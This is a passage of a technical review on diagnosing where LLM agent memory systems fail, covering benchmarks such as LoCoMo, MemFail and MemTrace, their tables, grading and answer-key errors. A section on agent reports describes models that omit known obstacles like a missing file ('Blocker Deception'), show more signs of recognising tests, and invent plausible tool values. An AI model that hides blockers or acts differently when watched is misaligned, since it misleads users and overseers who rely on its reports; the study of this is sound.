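In 2025, Anthropic described a possible internal mechanism based on a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers examined features, which are learned components of a model's internal activity that tend to respond to one kind of content. Some features are active by default and lead the model to say that it can't answer. When a question names a person the model has learned about, "known entity" features suppress this refusal and the model answers. The mechanism can misfire when the name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person, because the refusal is suppressed even though the model lacks the fact needed to answer.

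Something similar could happen in Amara's case, where the two entries make her familiar to the model but don't include where she writes her postcards. This is speculation, because Anthropic studied knowledge from training, and retrieved text may affect the model differently.

### Three ways to store and three ways to search

How often does the needed information fail to reach the model? *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks* compared three storage methods with three search methods, in all nine combinations, on the usual 1,540 LoCoMo questions. The store held one of the following:

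- Raw chunks, each containing three turns of conversation, which need no LLM to write.
- Extracted facts, which an LLM writes and updates in the style of mem0.
- Summaries, with one paragraph for each session.

The search used embeddings, keywords (BM25), or both, with GPT-5.2 picking the best entries from each method's top ten. Every search returned five entries, and GPT-5-mini wrote the answers. An LLM judge graded the answers and sorted the wrong ones into three types.

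| Store | Search | Correct | Retrieval failure | Use failure | Contradicts a retrieved entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | Embeddings | 77.9% | 15.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Raw chunks | Keywords | 59.2% | 35.3% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Raw chunks | Combined | 81.1% | 11.4% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Extracted facts | Embeddings | 72.2% | 21.2% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Extracted facts | Keywords | 49.4% | 46.3% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
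| Extracted facts | Combined | 77.3% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Summaries | Embeddings | 70.1% | 20.4% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Summaries | Keywords | 62.7% | 29.8% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Summaries | Combined | 73.3% | 18.2% | 7.1% | 1.4% |

Average accuracy was 57.1% with keywords, 73.4% with embeddings and 77.2% with the combined search. Retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of questions, and use failures affected 4% to 8%. The researchers conclude that search matters far more than storage, with an effect of 14 to 23 points compared with 3 to 8.

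The paper's own results don't match those ranges. Changing the search method moved accuracy by 11 to 28 points, depending on the store, and changing the store moved it by 8 to 13, depending on the search method. Most of the search effect comes from how poorly keyword search did on its own. Switching from embeddings to combined search added only 3 to 5 points. A developer already using embeddings with session summaries would have gained 3 points by switching to combined search and 8 by switching to raw chunks.

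The "retrieval failure" label also covers details that were never in the store, so the study can't rule out extraction as a cause. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure what was lost when memories were written, but their results suggest that some of it mattered. With the combined search, retrieval failures rose from 11.4% for raw chunks to 15.1% for extracted facts and 18.2% for summaries. Five summaries cover five whole sessions, while five raw chunks cover only about 15 of a conversation's roughly 600 turns. If the summaries had kept everything, they should have been more likely than the chunks to include the answer.

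The researchers also found a correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and the share of retrieved entries that were relevant. This doesn't separate the two causes either, because the judge counted an entry as relevant only if it could directly help produce the correct answer. An entry that had lost the key detail would probably count as irrelevant even if the search had found the right entry.

Use failures are probably somewhat more common than the table suggests. Human annotators classified 200 of the wrong answers and found 39 use failures, while the judge labelled 31 answers that way. The judge mislabelled 16 of the 39 use failures as retrieval failures, but only 7 of the 154 retrieval failures as use failures. The difference between the two totals is too small to change which type is more common.

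The last column counts only answers that directly contradict a retrieved entry, so it doesn't measure how often the model made something up. If the search returns nothing relevant and the model invents an answer, the judge's instructions would make that a retrieval failure. The judge would presumably classify "I don't know" the same way, since it doesn't match the reference answer. We therefore can't tell from the study how many of its retrieval failures were silent.

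### When the model has the entry and doesn't use it

Garg and colleagues also found few use failures, but their examples show how one can happen. In one example, a terrier named Nacho performs a barking routine only from the upstairs balcony. When the user asked whether Nacho would start the routine while sitting by the front door downstairs, the system retrieved entries linking it to the balcony, but the model still answered "Probably" and suggested that he might trot upstairs first. In another, Eldra makes bookmarks from pressed leaves in autumn. When asked whether she would make one in March, the model said "maybe" and speculated about leftover bookmarks.

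As with Marek's coin, the system had already weakened Nacho's rule when storing it. It changed "only" to "usually", which allowed the model to assume an exception.

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder use of memory, in which the agent has to act on what it remembers. To build each of the 400 tasks, the researchers started with a complete tool call, such as a flight booking, whose values came from the user's history. An LLM then wrote a request that left those values out, like "book that flight". The researchers discarded any request that another model could complete without the history.

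These requests are harder than LoCoMo's questions because they don't mention the information the agent needs to look up. "What is my budget?" points to an entry about a budget, but a request to book a hotel doesn't, even if the budget should limit the choice. A mistake may also be harder to spot, since a tool can accept a wrong value just as it would a right one.

Shen and colleagues scored the values in each tool call with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing values. Without any memories, the score was 10.0. The best ordinary search, which combined keywords and embeddings, reached 30.7, and increasing $k$ from 5 to 10 didn't raise the score. When they supplied exactly the memories each task needed, the score rose to 53.8.

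They take the 23-point gap as evidence that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but even with perfect retrieval the score is 46 points short of the maximum, twice that gap. Some of this shortfall may come from the benchmark, since experts found that only 91.3% of a sample of tasks truly depended on memory, and a strict comparison can reject a reasonable value. But the model often had the evidence and still filled in the call incorrectly.

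In an analysis of errors across different memory systems, the weaker systems usually failed because the search did not return the needed evidence. In the stronger systems, a larger share of failures came from evidence that the model retrieved but did not use, though retrieval misses were still the largest category.

The LoCoMo study shows the same shift when use failures are measured as a share of wrong answers. With raw chunks, that share rose from about one in eight under keyword search to one in three under the combined search. As a share of all questions, use failures stayed at 4% to 8% whatever the search method. A model can only misuse an entry that it receives, so use failures account for more of the remaining errors as search improves.

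Shen and colleagues also found that the score could depend on where the evidence appeared in the history. With A-MEM, it fell from about 36 to about 25 when the earliest evidence came in the second quarter of the history. A simpler retrieval system stayed above 30 wherever the evidence was. The systems often cut short long or structured values, such as web addresses, or changed characters in them, and even a small change can make an address unusable.

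The largest errors occurred when the user had never specified a value. The models should have used the tool's default, but they often failed to notice that the value was missing and made up a plausible one, sometimes borrowing from unrelated parts of the history. For instance, if a user has never said which airport they prefer, an agent might pick one from an old conversation about somebody else's trip, and the booking would go through.

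The seven memory systems ran on Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The average score across the systems rose from 20.4 with the smallest model to 28.9 with the largest, and most of the improvement had appeared by 32 billion parameters. Current models may well make better use of what they retrieve.

### Obstacles that the agent leaves out of its report

A more capable model won't necessarily tell the user when something is missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models, released in November 2026, performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

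*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a summary of the system card that describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In OpenAI's tests, the model had run into the problem and left it out of its report. This is an important difference from Amara's case, where the model had no way to tell that the hometown condition was missing.

Instructions seem to work better on this kind of silence, since an instruction to report problems can help only if the model has noticed one. OpenAI reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. But when Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, fabrication on partial data didn't fall at all.

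These tests did not measure agent memory, but a memory search that returns nothing useful is an obstacle much like a missing file. An agent might look for the user's dietary restrictions, find none recorded, and present Friday's menu without mentioning the search. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, so it may behave differently in ordinary work.

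## Can tests with known answers find the failed step?

Developers can't rely on an agent to report its own memory failures, but they can test for them. A tester tells the agent a fact, later asks a question that depends on it, and then looks for the fact at each step in between. For the peanut allergy, the tester would ask:

1. Does anything in the store mention the allergy?
2. Do the entries still show whose allergy it is, what causes it and how severe it is?
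3. Did the search return the right entry for the question about Friday's dinner?
4. Did the model take the allergy into account when it wrote the menu?

The first "no" identifies the failed step. Garg and colleagues use these checks in this order in MemFail and count a "no" as a storage, summary, retrieval or reasoning error, respectively. Someone has to know the right answer in advance, so the method is good for finding which step failed but not for detecting that a failure has happened.

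The first two checks don't separate extraction from retention perfectly, because most open-source memory systems do both in a single function and the grader can check only the finished store. Garg and colleagues therefore made the first check easy to pass. Any trace of the fact is enough, even if the system has attached it to the wrong person, and the second check then catches the error. Still, if a system garbles a fact during extraction and then writes nothing, the store looks the same as if retention had rejected a good summary. MemFail counts this as a storage error by convention.

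### How the order of checks assigns blame

Agent A, from the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, shows why the order of the checks matters. The answering model lacked the fact it needed for 273 questions, because extraction had lost 100 facts, retention 45 and retrieval 128. Checking the steps in order recovers these numbers. A tester who looks only at what reached the model would blame retrieval for all 273. The "retrieval failure" label in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks* has the same problem. A developer who acted on such a label would work on search, although more than half of agent A's losses happened before retrieval.

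Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, study agents that remember images as well as text, and they state the rule precisely. A step is faulty for a needed fact $f$ if its input $x$ states the fact and its output $y$ does not:

$$x \models f \quad \text{and} \quad y \not\models f$$

Each failure is attributed to the earliest faulty step. In one of their examples, an agent stores a photo of a wallflower with the label "frangipani". When the user later asks which photos show frangipani, the agent finds this entry, cites it and returns the wallflower. The search and answer steps both worked correctly given the wrong label, so a tester who only compares the answer with the cited entry will find nothing wrong.

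Jiang and colleagues applied the rule to 467 wrong answers from an agent running on a small model with 4 billion parameters. They replaced each step's output with a correct one and checked whether the answer recovered. This identified the source of 394 failures, of which 18% began in extraction, 10% in retention, 34% in retrieval and 38% in use. They could not attribute the other 73.

Even a precise rule for finding the failed step needs conventions for deciding which step is at fault. Sometimes a system merges a fact into a long entry that the search then fails to find. Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to the merge, because splitting the entry again restores the answer. MemFail's checks would classify it as a retrieval failure, because the fact is still intact in the store.

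Naming only the first failed step also hides faults in later steps. Agent A's search misses 15% of the facts it looks for, so it would presumably have missed about 22 of the 145 facts that never reached it. If a developer fixed extraction and retention, those 22 would appear as new retrieval failures.

The result also depends on how strictly the grader reads an entry. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill, but the system stored that Pixel is "often" drawn there. They call this a storage failure, although their first check should pass if any trace of the fact survives. They labeled the same kind of damage differently when a system weakened the rule about Nacho's barking from "only" to "usually", attributing that error to the answering model.

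### What MemFail plants

MemFail has five datasets, each designed to strain particular steps. LLMs wrote them, and Garg and colleagues checked every item by hand.

| Dataset | What the agent is told | Intended weak point | Graded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-Facts (Easy) | A rule in one sentence of a short essay, such as Sylas drawing elaborate maps only after a negotiation | Extraction | 100 |
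| Conditional-Facts (Hard) | The same kind of rule, spread over three separated sentences | Extraction | 100 |
| Coexisting-Facts | Two to five preferences of one kind, each in its own conversation | Retention and retrieval | 100 |
| Persona-Retrieval | An essay about a named person with four or five unusual details | Retention | 300 |
| Long-Hop | A chain of two to four linked facts, all in different conversations | Retrieval | 92 |

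The two Conditional-Facts sets use the same characters and rules, so any difference in scores comes from how the essay presents the rule. In a hard example, Gideon paints tiny sailboats inside used teacups when a childhood keepsake makes him wistful. One sentence mentions the painting, another mentions the keepsakes and the nostalgia they cause, and a third describes the ritual reappearing in "those wistful, quiet moods". The essay never connects them with "if" or "when". The question is whether Gideon would paint now that somebody has found his old toy soldier in the attic, and the correct answer is yes.

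Checking each step also prevents lucky guesses from counting as successes. In the easy set, the right answer is "no" for 68 of the 100 questions, so an agent with no memory could score 68% by always answering "no". MemFail would still mark these answers as failures because the rule was never in the store.

### How the memory systems failed

Garg and colleagues tested mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem, along with their Verbatim-RAG baseline. No system did best on everything.

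| System | What it stores | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| mem0 | Short separate facts | Several preferences of one kind | Drops details from long essays |
| A-MEM | Long linked notes | Fewer details lost at extraction | Uses many more tokens without better retrieval |
| StructMem | A graph of people and things | Chains and conditional rules | Several preferences of one kind |
| Verbatim-RAG | Whole conversations | Conditional rules | Chains and several preferences of one kind |

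Mem0 was the only system that often lost facts altogether. Its LLM has to issue a separate command for each fact, and it issued too few on the long essays in Persona-Retrieval. The other systems usually kept some trace of each fact, and their failures came almost entirely from lost details or from search. All four compressed the hard conditional rules too much, as happened with Thorne's motivation threshold.

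SimpleMem is harder to classify because Garg and colleagues don't identify a weakness particular to it, and their paper describes it in one place as compressing conversations and in another as storing them verbatim.

They also tried GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 as the LLM inside each memory system, while GPT-5-mini answered the questions throughout. The stronger models rarely helped, so the researchers conclude that the design of these systems limits performance more than the model's intelligence does.

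That conclusion is probably too strong. With 100 questions, a measured score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 60%, so the test could miss a useful gain. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) found that the model writing the memories mattered a great deal. The study had two small models of similar size write notes on the same histories. In a preliminary check, Qwen2.5-7B's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B's longer notes kept 64.5%.

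### How far to trust the grader

GPT-5-mini also did the grading in MemFail. To check it, Garg and colleagues graded 100 examples by hand. GPT-5-mini's grades matched theirs for 98% of the answers and 98.4% of the error types. The second figure is based on 364 judgements, because some questions depend on several facts, and six of those judgements differed from the human ones.

All six disagreements were between neighbouring categories. In four, one side labelled a fact missing and the other labelled it damaged. In the other two, the grader labelled the fact damaged and the humans labelled the failure a retrieval error. Neither the humans nor the grader found any reasoning errors in the sample, so the check doesn't show whether the grader can recognise a model that ignores the right entry.

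MemFail's finding that such errors are rare partly depends on this. Garg and colleagues separately argue that if irrelevant entries were confusing the model, reasoning errors should rise as the search returns more entries. Going from 5 to 20 entries made little difference, except on questions about people the agent knew nothing about.

Use failures are much more common in some other tests. *LazyMem* (2026) describes a system that stores raw messages and compresses them only after a question arrives. Three experts assigned each of its errors to the first step that failed. On LoCoMo, they attributed 24 of the smaller version's 60 errors to retrieval, 12 to compression and 24 to the model answering wrongly despite having the necessary information. In one of these last 24 errors, the memory correctly preserved "a few days ago", but the model gave the date of the message instead of counting back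 from it.

Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Most MemFail questions require the model to apply one rule or list some preferences, while LoCoMo questions often require a date or an inference. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* criticises LoCoMo and LongMemEval for mixing memory with reasoning in this way. For example, one LoCoMo question is about what Jon and Gina have in common, and the expected answer is that both lost their jobs and decided to start businesses. An agent could remember these facts about each person and still fail to connect them.

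### Taking the memory away

Some simpler tests don't need a grader to inspect the store. The simplest is to ask the question again without any memory. If the agent still answers correctly, the question doesn't test its memory. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, a user claimed that swallowed watermelon seeds grow inside the stomach and later asked about it. The system retrieved nothing, but the model still correctly answered that they don't. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks* includes a no-memory comparison for every question.

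*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) uses this test to decide which tasks to include. Its 600 tasks ask an agent to do something in a simulated app. In one, the user mentions in January that they still go to Blue Bottle if they are out early enough. Later they say they are out early and ask for a small latte, without naming a café. The benchmark includes a task only if GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in both runs with the relevant messages and failed in both runs without them.

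Two failed runs are weak evidence that the answer can't be guessed. If a model could guess correctly 30% of the time, it would still fail both runs 49% of the time, and the task would pass this part of the check. The procedure also leaves out tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna can't do even with the right messages, which may favour that model over the others. GPT-5.6-Luna reached 70.7% with its best memory system, while MiniMax M3 reached 47.8% and Claude Sonnet 5, in a different agent program, reached 35.8%. Rathi and colleagues work at Mem0, whose product came first in two of the three set-ups they tested.

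A tester can also remove one piece of evidence at a time. *LazyMem* tested Qwen3-32B this way on 40 LongMemEval questions. The model answered 77.5% correctly when it had every message it needed, 18.0% when one was missing, and 10.0% when all were missing. Adding up to five other messages did not measurably lower accuracy, but adding all the other messages from the surrounding conversation lowered it to 42.5%.

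### Supplying the right entry

The opposite test skips the search and gives the model the correct entry. If the answer becomes correct, the search failed. If the answer is still wrong, the tester can supply the original conversation instead to check whether the entry had lost information.

Goyal and Ray turn this into a measurement. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, using random codes as answers so that a model couldn't know or guess them. Let $a_{\text{normal}}$ be the accuracy in ordinary use, $a_{\text{stored}}$ the accuracy when the model receives the correct stored items, and $a_{\text{raw}}$ the accuracy when it receives the original events. The losses are

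$$L_{\text{retrieval}} = a_{\text{stored}} - a_{\text{normal}}, \qquad L_{\text{construction}} = a_{\text{raw}} - a_{\text{stored}}, \qquad L_{\text{reader}} = 1 - a_{\text{raw}}$$

and they add up to the total error, $1 - a_{\text{normal}}$. "Construction" covers extraction and retention together. If the search misses an entry that had already lost the fact, supplying the entry changes nothing, so the loss counts as construction. The subtraction therefore assigns blame to the earlier fault, as MemFail's ordered checks do.

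These are the losses in percentage points, averaged over the two small models:

| What the store holds | Total error | Retrieval | Construction | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes written by a model | 58.4 | 3.6 | 46.7 | 8.1 |
| Pieces of the original text | 45.0 | 36.4 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

An agent with either store would be wrong about half the time, but the two stores would need completely different repairs. Retrieval may lose more of the notes in other systems, because here the reader received about 111 of a maximum 128 kibibytes of notes, so the search could miss very little. The text store used a basic search that returned eight pieces.

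Giving a model the labelled evidence doesn't always produce the best possible score. In *LazyMem*'s tests on LongMemEval, Qwen3-32B scored 82% with the labelled messages, 84% with the complete sessions that contained them, and 93% with LazyMem. *LazyMem* suggests that the labelled messages can miss evidence scattered across sessions, while whole sessions add distractions. Goyal and Ray had a related problem with a third kind of store, a graph of facts. The model did worse with isolated facts from the graph than when it followed the links as usual, so they left the graph out of this analysis.

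Running controls can reveal mistakes in the evaluation itself. Goyal and Ray first confirmed that scores fell to floor level without memory, recovered when the model had the correct evidence, and fell further when more of the memory store was damaged. These checks exposed four bugs in their own work, including one that cut answers short and another that reused saved replies when the model should have answered again.

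Their tests also revealed a silent failure that occurs when a developer replaces the model that computes embeddings but re-embeds only part of the store. The old and new embeddings aren't comparable, even if both are lists of 1,024 numbers. Re-embedding the whole store with a newer model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while re-embedding half of it raised accuracy by only 5.0 points. The database kept returning results without an error.

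Averages can hide a failure too. Qwen's accuracy fell by 13.3 points when it read notes written by Llama instead of its own, while Llama's rose by 9.9 points when it read Qwen's notes. The average change is a drop of 1.7 points, and a developer who saw only that figure would conclude that changing which model writes the notes hardly matters.

### Changing one stored fact

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the entry. A tester can check by changing the entry and seeing whether the answer changes too. If the tester replaces "severe peanut allergy" with "severe shellfish allergy", the agent should start leaving prawns off the menu. If it still leaves off peanuts, it is getting the peanut allergy from somewhere else.

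Jiang and colleagues plant errors of this kind, but a changed answer isn't enough for them to blame the error. Any edit changes the text that the model later receives, and the model's output also varies by chance. They therefore run each test twice, once with the planted error and once with an edit that only reorders the sentences. The damage due to the error is the difference between the two runs:

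$$\text{excess failure rate} = \frac{W_{\text{error}} - W_{\text{harmless}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions the agent answered correctly before any edit, and each $W$ is the number of those it got wrong after the edit. As a further check, they restore the original fact and ask again.

Of 267 answers that became wrong, 209 became correct again after the researchers restored the fact. Another 55 changed by chance or also changed after the harmless edit, and three stayed wrong. Without these checks, the researchers would have wrongly blamed the planted errors for about a fifth of the wrong answers. The errors did the most damage when no other entry contained the fact, so an answer may stay the same only because the store has a second copy of the fact.

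### Asking about things the user never said

The remaining control is a question with no answer in the store. An agent that works properly should abstain, so an answer reveals that the agent is guessing. About half of MemFail's Persona-Retrieval questions have no stored answer. For example, a tester might store an essay about Yuki Tanaka, who refuses to eat shellfish, and then ask whether Noah Brooks eats it.

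The four memory systems did well on these questions, but the questions may be flawed. The dataset takes the names for its 100 essays from a list of 30, and the grader's instructions allow for several people with the same name in one store. Another essay could therefore be about a Noah Brooks, which would make "I don't have information about Noah Brooks" the wrong answer.

*ATANT v1.1* (2026), a comparison of memory benchmarks, found that 444 of LoCoMo's 446 questions of this type have an empty reference answer. The scoring script distributed with mem0's code compares each reply with the reference answer and returns "false" whenever the reference is empty, so an agent that correctly abstains would get the same mark as one that invents an answer. Chhikara and colleagues left these questions out of their evaluation, as did Zep, a competitor of Mem0.

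### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

All of these tests assume the answer key is right. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (March 2026) reported 99 errors that affect scores among the 1,540 questions researchers usually use, or 6.4%. In 24 cases, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. In another, somebody speaking on a Thursday mentions "last Saturday", but the key gives the date of a Sunday instead. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation only mentions "this beauty" with a picture of a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search term the dataset's creators used to find the picture, and memory systems don't receive that term.

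Penfield Labs published the full list of errors and the scripts for repeating the audit. It doesn't say in the article whether it has a commercial interest in memory systems. Readers need to know this because a company that sells one could benefit from discrediting a benchmark its competitors cite.

The error rate has good independent support. *LazyMem*'s three experts checked 314 questions from two of the ten conversations against the source and found 19 wrong reference answers, or 6.1%. *Mnemosyne* (2025) had also reported inaccurate answers months before the audit. For example, the key says that John's degree might be in political science, public administration or public affairs, but the researchers thought there was a clear case for their system's answer, mechanical engineering. Several later papers repeat the audit's 6.4% figure without checking it. One is *DolphinBench*, by researchers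 at Mem0, which advertises a score of 92.5 on the audited benchmark.

Penfield Labs concludes that a perfect system could score only about 93.6%. That limit holds if the judge always follows the answer key. But a lenient judge could accept answers to the faulty questions that don't match the key, so a system could score above 93.6% without having learned the key's errors.

### Was the judge too lenient?

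Penfield Labs also tested this by generating a wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions. It graded the answers with GPT-4o-mini, using the settings and prompts from published evaluations, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 62.81% of them. The model caught about 89% of specific mistakes, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers, even though they missed every detail.

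An agent that finds the right conversation but has lost the details will tend to give vague answers, such as mem0's reply about Sarah Garcia's friends, "Positive influence on career growth". If the judge accepts such an answer, the missing fact doesn't affect the score.

Penfield Labs goes too far, however, in saying that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and a share $r$ of the wrong ones. A system with true accuracy $a$ then scores

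$$a + r(1-a)$$

With $r = 0.63$, systems with true accuracies of 60% and 80% would score 85.2% and 92.6%. The judge shrinks the 20-point gap to about 7 points, but the better system still ranks first. The order could change if one system's wrong answers were much vaguer than the other's. A developer who tunes a system to the score might also reward vagueness.

On answers from real systems, *LazyMem* found the opposite problem. Its experts reviewed all 3,768 grades that a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had given to 12 methods on LoCoMo, and found 294 mistakes. In 293 of them, the judge had rejected a right answer. It had accepted only one of roughly 1,280 wrong answers, a total calculated from the published scores. Correcting the mistakes raised each method's score by 4 to 11 points and changed some of the rankings.

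The two results are compatible because Penfield Labs used an older judge and wrote answers intended to get past it, while real systems make many errors that are easy to spot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the experts on 97.4% of grades on LongMemEval, compared with 92.2% on LoCoMo, but it accepted a larger share of the wrong answers on LongMemEval (16 of about 317, or 5%). It also sometimes rejected a right answer because the agent had added a caution such as "no exact date is given", so the score may penalise agents for admitting uncertainty.

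Vague answers are hard to grade consistently. *A-TMA* (2026) compared a Llama 3.3 70B judge with a human who graded the same 100 answers. The two agreed on 93% when they graded answers only as acceptable or not. When they could also grade an answer as partially correct, agreement fell to 80% overall and 72% on LoCoMo. Many of the disagreements involved answers that named the right person or thing but left out a required detail.

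Word matching doesn't solve this. *ATANT v1.1* points out that the script in mem0's code also grades answers to LoCoMo's largest group of questions by looking for the reference phrase in the reply. The script therefore passes a long reply that happens to contain the phrase and fails a short, correct paraphrase.

Even a correct answer key doesn't help much if the questions reveal what the agent needs to remember. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Locomo-Plus*, add cases where an earlier remark should shape a later answer even though the user doesn't refer to it. For instance, an agent should connect "I just adopted a rescue dog" with a later question about pet food. They found that these cases expose failures that existing benchmarks miss, and that neither matching words nor telling the model what type of task it faces is a good way to test them. According to Penfield Labs, the new benchmark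 also keeps all 1,540 original questions, including the 99 with faulty answers.

### Planting facts in a working agent

Most of this evidence comes from conversations generated by LLMs or scripts, and Garg and colleagues warn that MemFail's results don't predict how a system will perform in deployment. The agents in DolphinBench also finish processing several years of messages before they receive any task. In real use, new conversations keep arriving between questions, so an entry that passes a test could later be overwritten.

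A developer can still run a small test on a working system, for example after changing the model. Goyal and Ray used 20 of their 160 questions as a quick check. Accuracy on the 20 correlated fairly closely with accuracy on the other 140 (0.86), but predictions of the latter were typically off by about 10 points. They recommend using the check to stop obviously bad changes, but not to approve good ones. On a single history, it could easily miss the 7-point loss from re-embedding only half the store.

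More planted questions would give a more precise estimate of how often the system loses planted facts, but not of how often it loses other facts. A tester can't check whether the system has kept one user's allergy without already knowing about the allergy.

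## Can an execution record show where an error began?

To explain a failure that a real user ran into, a developer needs a record of what the agent did, because a test with planted facts can't explain it. This record is usually a log, which lists the agent's operations in the order they ran.

Suppose extraction correctly stored the user's peanut allergy in March, but an update in May overwrote it with the news that a nephew had outgrown his own allergy. In June, the search for Friday's dinner returned five recipes, and the agent suggested satay. The log contains all three events, but thousands of lines separate them and nothing connects them. A developer who reads back from the satay suggestion first finds a search that returned no allergy entry, so the search appears to be at fault, even though the error began with the May update.

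Reading the whole log is rarely practical. *MemTrace*, a May 2026 study by researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, found that the logs of four memory systems each exceeded a million tokens, and those of the more advanced systems approached ten million.

### The record as a graph

*MemTrace* adds the missing connections by recording what each operation read and what it produced. The result is a graph with two kinds of node. Variables are pieces of data, such as a message, a stored entry or a prompt, and operations are the steps that turn some variables into others. The peanut failure looks like this, with operations in square brackets:

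```
m1 --> [extract 1] --> e1 --+
                            +--> [update] --> e2 --+
m2 --> [extract 2] --> f ---+                      +--> [search] --> R --> [answer] --> A

q ---+
```

Here m1 is the March message and e1 is the allergy entry. The May message m2 yields f, the fact about the nephew, and the update turns e1 into e2. The June question q leads to the search results R and the answer A. The drawing omits the rest of the store. Along the arrows, only one operation comes between m1 and the update, however much the agent did between March and May. The allergy is in e1 but not in e2, so the update lost it.

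Drawing this graph requires a record that e1 and e2 are two versions of one entry. Common logging tools record function calls but generally not how one piece of data depends on another. *MemTrace* therefore introduces a Python package, smartcomment, that keeps every version. Developers add short statements to the memory system's code wherever an event is worth tracing.

A real mem0 failure followed the same pattern as the invented example. The memory held an entry about a new tennis racket from a sports store downtown. An update changed the entry to "Currently focusing on improving tennis game with a new racket", and the agent could no longer say where the racket came from when asked.

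### Which operation is to blame?

*MemTrace* defines its target as the earliest decisive faulty operation. Let $Z(\mathcal{G})$ be 1 if the run recorded in graph $\mathcal{G}$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. An operation $o$ is a candidate if its output is wrong and every operation upstream of it worked correctly. To decide whether it is decisive, imagine replacing its output with the correct one and having every later operation work perfectly. Call this idealised run $\mathcal{G}^{(o,*)}$. If $Z(\mathcal{G}^{(o,*)}) = 0$, the operation belongs to the set $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})$ of decisive ones, and the target is the member with the earliest time $t_o$:

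$$o^* = \underset{o \in \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})}{\arg\min}\; t_o$$

In the peanut example, the search isn't a candidate, because the faulty update is upstream of it. The update is the target.

The idealised repair only defines the correct diagnosis, and people or models judge from the record which operation fits that definition. Nobody runs the repair, because replaying every later conversation after each possible repair would take too much computation. A real replay could also fail at a later step, so a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that repairing the operation will repair the answer.

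The idea of finding where an error began comes from research on agents that work together on a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) called an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and took the earliest such error as the cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one failed run can pass this test. Choosing the earliest is therefore a convention.

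Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Chen of HaluMem) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake but missed it, they blame that component instead. Suppose the peanut agent had a final step that checked menus against the original March conversation, and that check failed. The cause would still be the May update under *MemTrace*'s rule, but it would be the failed check under this one. A developer could reasonably want to fix either, but a diagnosis that is right under one rule would count as wrong under the other.

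### Following a fact forwards

*MemTrace* gives the graph to an LLM, which starts from the original messages and works towards the answer:

1. The program joins the question to the correct answer and uses the result to search the original messages, by embeddings and by keywords. The best eight messages and the question go on a list of variables to explore, which can hold 16.
2. The program takes the earliest variable on the list and shows the model every operation that read or produced it.
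3. The model judges whether each operation did its job. If so, it adds the relevant outputs to the list and carries on downstream.
4. The search ends when the model names the faulty operation or reaches 200 steps.

For the peanut failure, the correct answer would mention the allergy, so step 1 should find m1. The model would pass the first extraction, move on to e1 and find the update.

The same study tested a variant called MemTrace-OBS, which removes the arrows. The model gets a list of operations in time order and can search it for any word or pattern.

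### How often the diagnosis was right

To test these methods, the researchers ran four memory systems on questions from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RealMem, another conversation benchmark, and collected 1,514 wrong answers. The systems were mem0, EverMemOS, a RAG store of unedited text, and a "long-context" baseline with a 32,000-token window of conversation. Five team members then examined failures, with three people on each case, until they had 40 genuine failures for each system. The graphs they used averaged about 2,260 nodes. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of their first labels, and the team resolved these disagreements by majority vote or discussion.

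While collecting these 160 failures, the annotators set aside 67 other cases, 29% of all those they labelled, because the benchmark was at fault. In one, LoCoMo's answer key lists six wins for John, but the evidence it cites supports only five. A modest error rate in an answer key becomes a large share of the failures, because a system that works properly is still marked wrong on those questions. Developers who investigate wrong answers will therefore spend some of their time looking for memory errors that never happened.

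Mem0 and the long-context baseline more often lost information early, during extraction or updates, whereas most failures in RAG and EverMemOS occurred during retrieval or answering. Some of EverMemOS's failures came from the component that re-ranks search results. Every system sometimes answered wrongly even when given the right entries. The comparison isn't quite fair because LoCoMo supplied the largest share of the failures for mem0 and EverMemOS, while LongMemEval supplied most of those for the other two.

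The table shows how often GPT-5.4 named the exact faulty operation. The method in the first row reads the log in a single pass.

| Method | Long-context | RAG | mem0 | EverMemOS | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
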